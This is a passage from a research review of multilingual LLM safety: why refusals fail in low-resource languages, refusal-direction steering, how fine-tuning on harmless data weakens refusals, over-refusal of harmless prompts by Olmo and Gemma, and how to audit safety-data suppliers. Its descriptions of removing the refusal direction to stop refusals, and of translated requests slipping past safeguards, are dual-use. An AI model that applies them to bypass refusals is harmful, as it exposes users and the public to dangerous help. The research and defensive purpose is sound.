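| The model doesn't understand the request | It also answers harmless requests badly, and many of its non-refusals are garbled or off-topic |
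| It understands but doesn't recognise the harm | It answers harmless requests well, but its internal states for harmful and harmless requests overlap |
| It recognises the harm but doesn't refuse | Its internal states differ for the two kinds of request, and a small internal change restores refusal |
| The test is faulty | The gap shrinks when native speakers correct the prompts or regrade the answers |

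More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model, on different prompts. Poor comprehension is often clear from the answers, and mistranslation explained few of the gaps in MultiJail. But a model that doesn't recognise a harmful request can give the same answer as one that recognises it but doesn't refuse, so researchers have examined the models' internal workings.

### How researchers read a model's internal state

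A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone who can download the model can record these activations. Researchers usually do so at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer.

To find a refusal direction, they run many harmful and harmless prompts through the model and compare the averages at one layer:

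direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

If each list had only two numbers, the averages might be (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (3, 4), and dividing that by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. To project a new prompt with activations (2, 4) onto this direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4, so the new prompt's score is closer to that of the harmful average.

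Researchers can also change the activations while the model is running. Removing the direction by subtracting the activations' projection onto it tends to stop refusals, and adding more of the direction tends to cause them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, not the XSafety team) tried this in 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Removing the English refusal direction made models comply with far more harmful requests in every language. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. Adding the English direction cut Gemma 2 9B's compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

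If languages share a refusal mechanism, something else must explain why models comply with translated harmful requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less cleanly outside English. English had the best separation score in all three models they measured, but the scores don't explain the differences among the other languages. Llama-3.1-8B separated the two kinds of prompt better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

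In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. Adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The English direction therefore has some effect even in languages where the model rarely refuses, but the model still complies often in those languages.

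Ivanova also concludes that directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language. The results support this better for Bashkir than for Tajik, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian.

### Can a model recognise harm without refusing?

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Qwen refused only 4.4% in Amharic.

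The team calculated one direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and even the weakest results were far above the 50% expected from guessing. This means the models held some information about harm even in languages such as Amharic, since otherwise harmful and harmless prompts would have gotten similar scores.

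However, harmful prompts scored lower overall in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 4. In English, harmful prompts average 6.4 and harmless ones 1.4, so the cut-off works. In Amharic, the averages are 3.4 and 0.4. The score still separates the two groups, but most harmful prompts fall below the cut-off.

Aziz and colleagues tried to correct this without retraining the models. They trained a small classifier on the activations, added the harmfulness direction when it labelled a prompt harmful, and removed the direction when it labelled a prompt harmless. One version used only high-resource data. Another also used 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier methods of the same general kind, which the team adapted to use the same data as the second version. These are the averages for the six low-resource languages:

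| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| New method, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| New method, with 32 + 32 local examples | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST, with the same examples | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, with the same examples | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

High-resource data alone helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse, lowering its difference from 26.6 to 19.0 points. The local examples raised it to 41.5 points.

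The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% of them were harmful prompts that the classifier labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier labelled correctly but Qwen still didn't refuse after the team added the direction. This was clearest in Amharic, where the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful prompts but Qwen refused only 32.2%.

### What the classifier can't show

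Aziz and colleagues conclude only that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures, which is a weaker claim than their paper's title. A classifier can detect harm in the activations even if the model doesn't use that information. Restoring refusal by adding the direction doesn't prove that the model recognized the harm either, because the same change made models refuse harmless requests in earlier work they cite.

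Another problem is that the harmful prompts come from jailbreak collections and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The two groups differ in topic and vocabulary, so the direction could partly detect words about crime rather than harmful intent. The classifiers also did well on harmful prompts from MultiJail and an Indonesian benchmark, but the team paired these with the same kind of harmless prompt. A stricter test would use harmful and harmless requests about the same subject, such as how to commit card fraud and how to report it.

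Poor comprehension is another possible explanation. The judge model counted garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so the models may have produced nothing dangerous for some of the 56% of harmful prompts they didn't refuse. The team also ran a translated multiple-choice exam to check that the correction didn't damage general ability. Before any correction, Qwen and Gemma scored 23–29% in the four languages tested, and Llama scored 25–35%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. The scores barely changed after the correction, but they had little room to fall. Either the models knew very little in these languages, or the exam measured their knowledge poorly.

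### Does less than 10% of the English signal survive?

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote a localised version of each. The researchers measured how much of the English refusal direction reappeared in each language at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B.

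In the two-number example, the English direction was (3, 4). If harmful Hausa prompts differ from harmless Hausa prompts by (2, −1), the share retained is:

(3 × 2 + 4 × −1) ÷ (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) = 2 ÷ 25 = 8%

The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. For the literal translations, the share was negative in six combinations. Localising the prompts made little difference to these figures. Within each language, the directions for literal and localised prompts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means the same direction).

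These results conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, even allowing for their different measures. The retained share is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts in a language, divided by the same gap in English. A small positive share is compatible with good separation if the scores within each group vary little, but a negative share means harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. Both teams tested Llama and Qwen in Swahili and Amharic. In three of the four combinations of model and language, Oppong and colleagues found a negative share, while Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance.

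Differences in the harmless prompts probably explain much of the conflict. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless prompts into every language. Oppong and colleagues used one dataset for English, another for Twi, a third for Amharic, and a fourth for Hausa and Swahili. Subtracting unrelated harmless text leaves differences of topic and style in the result, which can hide a shared harm signal. This subtraction also inflates the similarity between literal and localised prompts, because both calculations subtract the same harmless average. Repeating the measurement with translated harmless prompts would require few resources and could settle much of the disagreement.

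The choice of layer may matter too. Aziz and colleagues found that removing the direction had the most effect at layer 15 in Qwen but layer 10 in Llama. In Ivanova's test, the Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one at layer 30 but resembled it more at layers 35–40, so low similarity at one layer doesn't rule out a stronger match at another.

Oppong and colleagues also calculated the probability that a model would begin its reply with a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1%. This figure almost certainly misses many refusals, because it covers only a fixed list of phrases. One Llama reply that a native speaker judged safe starts with the Swahili for "I am not able to open" rather than an apology. In the 23-language study, Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili prompts.

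The native speakers' notes are better evidence, and much of it suggests poor comprehension. Qwen answered a Twi question in French because it mistook the language for Wolof, and answered an Amharic one in Chinese. Mistral replied to another Amharic question with strings that weren't real words. The paper presents a Swahili answer from Mistral as a clear case of understanding without refusal, but the appendix note on that answer describes the model's understanding as limited.

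### Are safety and language separate inside the model?

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) asked whether a developer can change a model's safety in one language without disturbing its use of that language. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that predicted harmful answers, harmless answers or the language of the prompt. The study covers Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in eight languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Vietnamese, but none of the low-resource languages above.

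In the later layers of Llama and Qwen, the features that predicted harmful answers pointed partly in the same directions as the language features. Gemma had much less overlap. Switching off five harm features in Hindi led all three models to give fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less Hindi. The share of fully fluent answers was 76% for Llama, 79% for Qwen and 95% for Gemma.

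Another experiment replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. Harmful answers fell by 2 to 6 points, depending on the model. The share of lines written in Vietnamese also fell, by 61 points in Qwen, where the two sets of features were most alike, by 5 in Gemma, and by less than 1 in Llama. Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that overlap between the feature sets predicts this side effect. The three models do rank in the same order on both measures, but that would happen by chance one time in six, so the Hindi result is important as a second case.

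The study doesn't show whether models recognise harm. Its "harm features" predict that the *answer* will be harmful, so they could reflect a decision to comply rather than knowledge that the request is dangerous. Its results are also hard to reconcile with its warning that refusal is harder to transfer between languages than harm detection. In Llama and Qwen, the features linked to harmless answers were more widely shared between languages than the harm features.

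### How the explanations compare

All three studies find that safety learned in English does not rely on a single mechanism that works equally well in every language. They disagree about how much English has in common with other languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that English shared the fewest safety features with other languages in the late layers, yet directions taken from English have strong effects in other languages. The two methods might measure different things, since one uses five features and the other uses an average over all the activations.

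| Finding | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| Adding or removing the English direction changes refusal in other languages | Intervention |
| Classifiers can find harm in low-resource activations, but the scores are lower | Correlation |
| Most low-resource prompts keep under 10% of the English signal | Correlation |
| Safety and language features overlap in Llama and Qwen | Correlation |
| Changing safety features can also change the output language | Intervention |

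The explanation that models recognize harmful requests but fail to refuse them is best supported for Gemma, where moving the cut-off fixed many failures. In the weaker models, poor comprehension seems a more likely explanation for failures in Twi and Amharic. None of these experiments is a good test of whether models miss harms that depend on local knowledge, but the safety filters in the Southeast Asian benchmark missed many such harms, even in English.

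The three main studies used only open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly from 2024. Outsiders can't record the activations of GPT or Claude models, and newer open models such as Qwen3.5 have almost no gap on plain translated requests. The relative importance of each cause could be quite different in the products people use now.

### What each explanation means for the data

| Explanation | What to collect first | What could go wrong otherwise |
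|---|---|---|
| Poor comprehension | Ordinary text and conversations in the language | Refusal training may teach the model to refuse whatever it can't read |
| Harm not recognised | Native harmful and harmless examples on the same topics, including slang and euphemism | Translated prompts may repeat harms the model already recognises |
| Harm recognised but not refused | Refusals in the language, with helpful answers to similar harmless requests | More labelled examples of harm may change little |
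| Faulty test | Corrected prompts and grades from native speakers | The developer pays to fix a gap that doesn't exist |

A developer can make a rough diagnosis before buying anything, even without access to activations. For each failed prompt, it could ask the model to translate the request into English and, in a separate conversation, to classify the request as harmful or harmless. A bad translation suggests poor comprehension. A good translation with the wrong classification suggests that the model did not detect the harm. If both are right, the developer probably needs examples of refusals more than descriptions of harm. However, asking about harm may lead the model to detect something it would otherwise have missed.

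The 32 + 32 examples in the correction experiment adjusted only a small classifier attached to the model, not the model itself. Training a model to refuse in Amharic could take many more examples, so the experiment shouldn't determine how much data to order.

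## Which training data weaken or strengthen safety across languages?

The most direct way to find out which data to collect is to change a model's training data and test the model again. Several experiments have done this in more than one language, and in some of them the model became less safe even though the new data contained nothing harmful.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

A company that wants its chatbot to write better Portuguese might fine-tune it on ordinary Portuguese questions and answers. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how this kind of fine-tuning affects refusals. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 everyday English prompts with answers, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and used Gemini to translate them into eight languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Irish. They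 then fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families using low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

Each model then received 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, both in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers checked every translation. The table shows how often the smallest model in each family complied before and after fine-tuning.

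| Model | Training language | Complied in English | Complied in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same test |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same test |
| | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
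| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | Same test |
| | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The largest relative increase was in a bigger model, Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests after training on harmless Portuguese data. But versions of this model trained on non-English data generally complied less often with harmful requests in English. A company that tested only in English could have concluded that the training made its model safer.

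A fourfold rise in compliance can sound worse than it is, because compliance usually started lower outside English. For example, a rate that rises from 5% to 20% has quadrupled but may still be below the English rate. The 43-point rise for Gemma 3 1B in Portuguese is more worrying, although it is a smaller multiple.

Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests, but it also complied with fewer harmless ones, so the drop doesn't mean it became safer. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the training was breaking the model. When they trained models for five passes through the data instead of one, compliance with harmful requests often dropped to zero for the same reason.

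The researchers' measurements give little support to another possible explanation, that the models became more fluent in Portuguese and so gave more usable harmful answers. When they tested how well the models predicted ordinary text in each language, only training on Irish had a consistently large effect. Irish is a special case because reviewers judged 17% of its training translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in the other languages.

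The main experiment used an aggressive training setting, but Gemma 3 1B's compliance in Portuguese still rose from 17.7% to 42.5% with a gentler one. The results for larger models are less clear. Llama-3.1-8B also complied more often in English after fine-tuning, but English data had a bigger effect than Hindi data, the reverse of the 1B result. The study therefore doesn't show which languages are risky to train on. It does support testing a fine-tuned model in both English and the new language, with some harmless prompts to check that the model still works.

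Fine-tuning a model on harmful data in one language can make it unsafe in others. Dan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small toxic dataset had this effect.

### State-controlled text in the training data

Pretraining text can also bias a model's answers in one language. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a *Nature* article reporting six studies of this effect, mostly about China. The researchers found that text scripted by China's Publicity Department appears often in open multilingual training datasets, and that widely used models had memorised distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. GPT-3.5 gave answers much more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in English.

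Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026) reports that human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government over 75% of the time. If the language made no difference, the figure would be about 50%.

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. Where governments had more control over the media, models portrayed them more favourably in the country's own language than in English. The researchers describe this result as correlational. English-language coverage of such governments may be unusually critical, which would produce the same difference even if the local text were no more favourable than in other countries. The China studies are stronger evidence because they trace the text from the training data to the model's answers.

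These findings concern political bias, not refusals, so they don't show that state media make a model more likely to help with a crime. They do matter for misinformation data, because a model used to label political claims in a language with heavily controlled media could reproduce the bias of its pretraining text. Developers could compare the model's labels with those of several people with different political views.

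### An early result from the Aya prompts

In 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues ran an early test of whether multilingual safety data can reduce harm. They used the Aya red-teaming prompts, which were written by paid native speakers, to train several versions of a model. The safest version gave 55% fewer harmful answers than the original according to the native speakers' grades, and 64% fewer according to GPT-4's.

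The training helped, but native speakers still judged a quarter of the answers harmful. The prompts mixed global and local harms, so these totals don't show which kind was more useful for training. The model is also two years old, and newer experiments start from models that give harmful answers much less often.

### A million prompts from 2,500 seeds

Neuwinger and colleagues built MSafeTemp to avoid needing a native speaker to write each prompt. As with their test prompts, a model translates a template with blanks in place of the harmful words, then fills in the blanks. In an invented template, "How do I make *[substance]* at home?", filling the blank with an illegal drug would make the prompt harmful, while "soap" would make it harmless with the rest of the wording unchanged.

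For some prompts, the model instead fills the blank from a "cultural card", a machine-generated list of groups, events and institutions connected with the language. Another model checks whether the finished prompts make sense and have the intended meaning.

The training data contain two kinds of harmless prompts. A model can answer the first kind in full, but a good answer to the second has to leave out some dangerous details while still being useful. The over-refusal scores use only the first kind.

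The part of the corpus intended for training and related tests has about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, all based on 2,500 English seeds. That is roughly 720 prompts per seed, so it contains far more wordings than distinct harms.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on refusals, helpful answers to harmless prompts and general instructions. They then used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate scoring model. The pairs came from the fine-tuned model. Each cell below gives the result before training, after fine-tuning and after preference optimisation.

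| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

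All four models gave fewer harmful answers by the end of training. The two Apertus models also refused fewer harmless prompts, while Llama refused about as many as before. Olmo became far more cautious, refusing a fifth of the harmless prompts even after preference training. Maths scores fell by 7 to 16 points, and Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that their general instruction data, not just the safety data, were partly responsible.

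The safety and refusal scores in the table come from the multilingual HarmBench prompts. None of the 200 HarmBench seeds appeared in the training data, but the same method produced both the training and test prompts, so a model could do well partly by learning their style. Tests from other sources gave more mixed results:

- On the Aya red-teaming prompts, all four models improved, but they had started at 2.1% or lower.
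- On PolyTox, a test of toxic text, Olmo and Apertus-v1.5 improved, while Apertus-8B went from 4.7% to 5.8% and Llama from 4.4% to 6.1%.
- On OR-Bench, a set of supposedly harmless prompts, Llama's refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. This may not be a failure, because the researchers' judge model considered about 20% of the prompts harmful.

Neuwinger and colleagues report that safety scores improved nearly as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included. The training part covers 44 languages and the HarmBench part covers 60, so at least 16 languages can be used to test this. The result is encouraging for languages with no safety data, although a model's score can also improve in a language it barely understands if it learns to refuse more often.

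They also trained the base version of Apertus-8B, which had only been through pretraining. After both stages, it gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the prompts, compared with 1.4% for the version that started from a finished chat model. For this model, at least, a developer could add the data at either point and get similar safety.

### Using a model's English answers as a teacher

Qin and colleagues avoid writing safe answers altogether. Their method, self-distillation, uses two copies of one model:

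1. The "student" receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example.
2. The "teacher" receives the same request with an English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
3. Training changes the student so that its probabilities for each next word move closer to the teacher's. The teacher doesn't change.

The student therefore learns to answer the Bengali request as the model would if it also had the English version. Some words matter more than others, since the first few often decide whether an answer is a refusal. The method gives each word a weight:

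weight = teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred word)

If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives the preferred word a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the student already gives it a probability of 0.95, the weight is only 0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on words where the teacher's certainty is high and the student gives the preferred word a low probability. On Llama-3-8B, this weighting lowered the average failure rate from 3.3% to 2.0%.

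The training prompts came from XSafety and were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The test used MultiJail, which covers those four languages and six untrained ones (Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese). The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The failure rates include both unsafe and incoherent answers. The averages for the six untrained languages are calculated from the published figures.

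| Training method | Failures, all ten languages | Failures, six untrained languages | Multilingual exam score | Cost of generating answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 28.9% | 48.2% | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% | 11.5% | 17.7% | $650 |
| Best preference method | 6.1% | 8.3% | 22.9% | $1,200 |
| Self-distillation | 2.0% | 2.5% | 48.2% | $0 |

The improvement carried over well to the untrained languages. In Swahili, failures fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. When two other models regraded the answers, the training methods ranked consistently.

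The comparison may overstate the harm from fine-tuning, though. Guessing on the four-option multiple-choice exam would score about 25%, so a score of 17.7% suggests that the fine-tuned model often failed to give a valid answer. When Neuwinger and colleagues mixed general instructions into their fine-tuning data, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 7 points on a similar English exam. Training on written refusals can therefore do much less damage than the table suggests.

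The $0 price is also slightly misleading because it covers only the answers. The method still needs accurate translations of the prompts. XSafety already had these, proofread by professional translators, but a developer starting with a new language would have to pay for them. Machine-generated answers cost only $650, so keeping the model's general ability seems a more important advantage than the saving.

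Results for Qwen-3-8B help explain its unusually high Swahili rate of 94.9% in the earlier MultiJail test. After self-distillation, the rate was still 63.8%, but this was made up of 6.7% unsafe answers and 57.1% invalid ones. Many of the original failures were probably garbled Swahili too. The average for the other nine languages fell from 13.5% to 3.9%.

The main results cover harmful prompts, general knowledge and maths, but not harmless prompts that sound alarming. Self-distillation could therefore have increased over-refusal without affecting any of these scores. This is a plausible risk because all the prompts used for self-distillation came from a safety benchmark.

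The method also depends on the model being safe in the teacher's language. English would be a poor choice for the Grok configurations that were least safe in English on MultiJail. When Qin and colleagues used Chinese as the teacher's language for Qwen-3-8B, it worked almost as well as English, so a developer could test several languages and use the safest.

### Does safety cost more usefulness outside English?

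Yoon and colleagues measured how much safety training reduces helpfulness in each language. They compared four models with copies from which they had removed the refusal direction. Both versions answered harmless prompts that sound alarming, and a judge model chose the more helpful answer. "Safety Cost" is the modified copy's win rate, so 50% means the two versions were equally helpful.

The paper concludes that the cost is consistently higher for users of other languages than for English users, but this fits only two of the four models. The average cost in five other languages was 19.3 points higher than in English for Gemma 3 27B and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5 72B. It was only 0.6 points higher for Llama 3.3 70B, and 10.3 points lower for Qwen3 32B.

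The judge usually preferred Gemma with its safeguards in every language. The copy without them had a win rate of about 17% in English and 37% in the other languages, so even Gemma's higher measured loss of helpfulness doesn't mean that its safeguards made it less helpful overall. Removing the refusal direction had also damaged the copy, which scored lower on general tests. The difference between English and the other languages is more informative than either win rate. It shrank to 6.2 points on ordinary prompts, which suggests that most of it comes from how Gemma handles requests that sound dangerous.

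The underlying refusal rates are easier to interpret. The next table combines unsafe answers on MultiJail with refusals on the hardest set of harmless prompts, averaged across Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, other languages | Harmless refused, English | Harmless refused, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4% | 6.7% | 22% | 42% |
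| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.7% | 5.2% | 12% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | 13.1% | 10% | 12% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.7% | 7.0% | 17% | 14% |

Gemma and Qwen2.5 are about as safe in the other languages as in English, but they refuse roughly twice as many harmless prompts in those languages. Llama's over-refusal is similar to its level in English, but it gives more unsafe answers. Gemma and Qwen2.5 probably need more examples of helpful answers to harmless requests in these languages, while Llama probably needs more examples of refusals. Ordering "multilingual safety data" without specifying which kind could make either problem worse.

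Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3-8B from its base model. Both used the same 60,000 multilingual examples, but one added another 20,000 ordinary examples and the other added 20,000 English safety examples. The Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages, so the English safety data made the model somewhat less helpful in English but not in the others. This fits the evidence that English safety training only partly carries over to other languages. However, the two sets of 20,000 examples also differed in language and writing style, and the experiment covers only one model.

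### Which design choices do the results support?

| Choice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Include harmless prompts with helpful answers in each language | Refusal training made Olmo overcautious; Gemma and Qwen2.5 refuse more harmless prompts outside English | Two studies show the problem, but neither isolates the effect of the harmless prompts |
| Use translated prompts for most of the training data | Large falls in harmful answers with templates and with self-distillation | Two studies |
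| Add prompts about local people and places | They expose different failures from translated prompts | One study, which tested finished models |
| Follow fine-tuning with preference training | It reduced over-refusal in all four models | One study |
| Retest after harmless fine-tuning, in English and the new language | Results in the two languages often moved in different directions | One main study, mostly of small models |
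| Include multi-turn conversations | These attacks work much more often than single requests | No training result in these studies |

The evidence for using local prompts is that they elicit partly different harmful behaviours from generic ones. Neuwinger and colleagues filled the blanks in the same prompt templates with either generic or local terms. The two kinds of prompt succeeded about equally often, but only 40–45% of the harmful behaviours that either kind elicited appeared with both. A test set with only generic terms would therefore miss some failures. This doesn't prove that local prompts are better for training, or that a native speaker's prompt is better than a machine's. A fair comparison would train one copy of a model on native speakers' prompts and another on the same number of translated prompts, then test both on new prompts from native speakers.

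Prompts labeled harmless need as much checking as those labeled harmful. Safety experts accepted only 65% of the "benign" labels in the MSafeTemp sample they reviewed. If the rest of the corpus is similar, some of its helpful answers are to requests experts would consider harmful, and training on them could weaken refusals. The low attack success rates after training suggest that this didn't cause a serious problem.

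Developers can justify keeping test seeds out of the training data without an experiment. Suppose a developer has 720 variants of each seed and randomly sets aside a tenth of all prompts for testing. On average, 72 variants of each seed would be in the test set and 648 in the training set, so the test would mostly measure how well the model handles new wordings of requests it was trained on. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this by assigning each seed, with all its variants, to either training or testing. Qin and colleagues went further by testing on datasets from different sources.

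There is evidence that models need safety training on multi-turn conversations, but none yet that such training works. Dan and colleagues cite work in which models became much more vulnerable as conversations grew longer, and hardly any native multi-turn safety data exist in Hausa or Swahili. MSafeTemp's prompts are all single messages, though its creators suggest using the localised ones to start longer automated attacks. Until someone trains on such conversations and tests the result, a developer can't assume that the low rates in these experiments would hold beyond the first message.

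## How can a buyer compare suppliers of safety data?

A developer that buys safety data in nine languages often can't read most of it, so it has to trust the supplier's own checks or pay someone else to check. RWS, a British language-services company that sells AI data through a unit called TrainAI, describes one such job in an undated case study, *TrainAI powers tech leader's AI data safety benchmarking*. The job was an audit of safety data from three major suppliers in French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. None of these languages falls below the 0.1% line for low-resource languages.

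A large technology company that had already worked with RWS for two years wanted help choosing between suppliers. RWS hid the suppliers' names from its evaluators, used the same criteria for all nine languages and had a licensed psychologist available. It reports 96% agreement, above its goal of 90–95%. The quality gaps between suppliers varied by language and subject, and the problems included spelling, grammar, fluency, cultural fit and safety.

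RWS doesn't name the client or the suppliers. It also doesn't publish the grading rules, the number of items, the error rates or the results for any supplier or language, so another buyer can't use the audit to choose a supplier. The size of the project is also unclear. In its summary, RWS claims more than 285 specialists and up to 13,000 hours of work a month, but in the main text it gives "up to 285" experts and links the monthly hours to earlier projects.

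RWS also has a commercial interest in the result. RWS's *TrainAI launches AI data services* advertises prompt writing, red-teaming and safety alignment, so the company may compete with the suppliers it audited. Hiding the suppliers' names stops an evaluator from favouring one of them, but RWS still designed the criteria and could gain work if all three did badly. A client could reduce the risk of bias by paying a university group to recheck a random tenth of the items.

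### Has anyone published an independent comparison?

A limited search found no independent study that compares the safety data of named suppliers. Most of the material it found came from sellers. For example, Kili Technology sells data labelling and discusses its own service in its ranking, *The best data labeling services in 2026 reviewed*. Welo Data advises companies to demand multilingual audits before they launch a product worldwide, but its published research tests models rather than suppliers' data.

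The closest public evidence concerns Hindi prompts for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI consortium MLCommons. Three main suppliers wrote prompts for the benchmark, and Tattle, an Indian civic technology organisation, wrote about 2,000 more in Hindi on hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) comments on a sample of another supplier's Hindi prompts. Tattle judged that the hate prompts came from American English, because several concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who aren't the main targets of hate in India. It also found the language too formal, and said the prompts on sex-related crimes were more relevant but left out many Indian practices and settings.

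Tattle's view is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, because Tattle knew that another supplier had written the prompts and gives no counts. It is consistent with the *Robust Assessment Standard* from MLCommons, the buyer, which lists machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture as known limitations of the main suppliers' work. The standard also announces an analysis of both sets of prompts.

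Even a careful analysis of those two sets wouldn't compare the suppliers fairly. When MLCommons invited suppliers to apply in 2024, it offered either a pilot project with a smaller budget or a larger contract covering every required hazard and language. Tattle's pilot covered two hazards in one language, while the main suppliers had to cover far more. Differences in quality could therefore come from the assignment as much as from the supplier.

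### Why 96% agreement may mean little

Suppose two labellers check 1,000 items for errors:

| | Second labeller flags | Second labeller doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller flags | 10 | 20 |
| First labeller doesn't flag | 20 | 950 |

The two labellers give the same verdict on 960 of 1,000 items, so agreement is 96%. Each flags 30 items, or 3%, so chance agreement is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.18%. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.31. Of the 50 items that at least one labeller flags, both flag only 10.

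A third labeller who passed everything without reading it would agree with each of the other two 97% of the time, more often than those two agree with each other.

The same 96% agreement can also result from excellent work. If both labellers flagged 480 items, neither flagged another 480, and each flagged 20 that the other didn't, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.92. RWS doesn't say which statistic it used or how many items its evaluators flagged, so its figure fits either case. It also doesn't say who agreed with whom, which could be two evaluators or an evaluator and a supervisor.

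Agreement between evaluators seems to depend on the task. RWS's *How TrainAI validated LLM translations across 14 rare language pairs* reports 70–85% agreement among three expert evaluators, which is lower than in the safety audit. The translation project wasn't necessarily worse, because translation quality may be harder to judge, or the safety data may have contained few errors to disagree about.

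Labellers can also reach high agreement by secretly pasting their items into the same chatbot. In *TaP* (2025), language models that chose the better of two answers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the agreement among people, so labellers who do this could look unusually reliable. A buyer should ask for the full table of counts in each language and for a separate check against answers known to be correct.

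### A fair comparison, step by step

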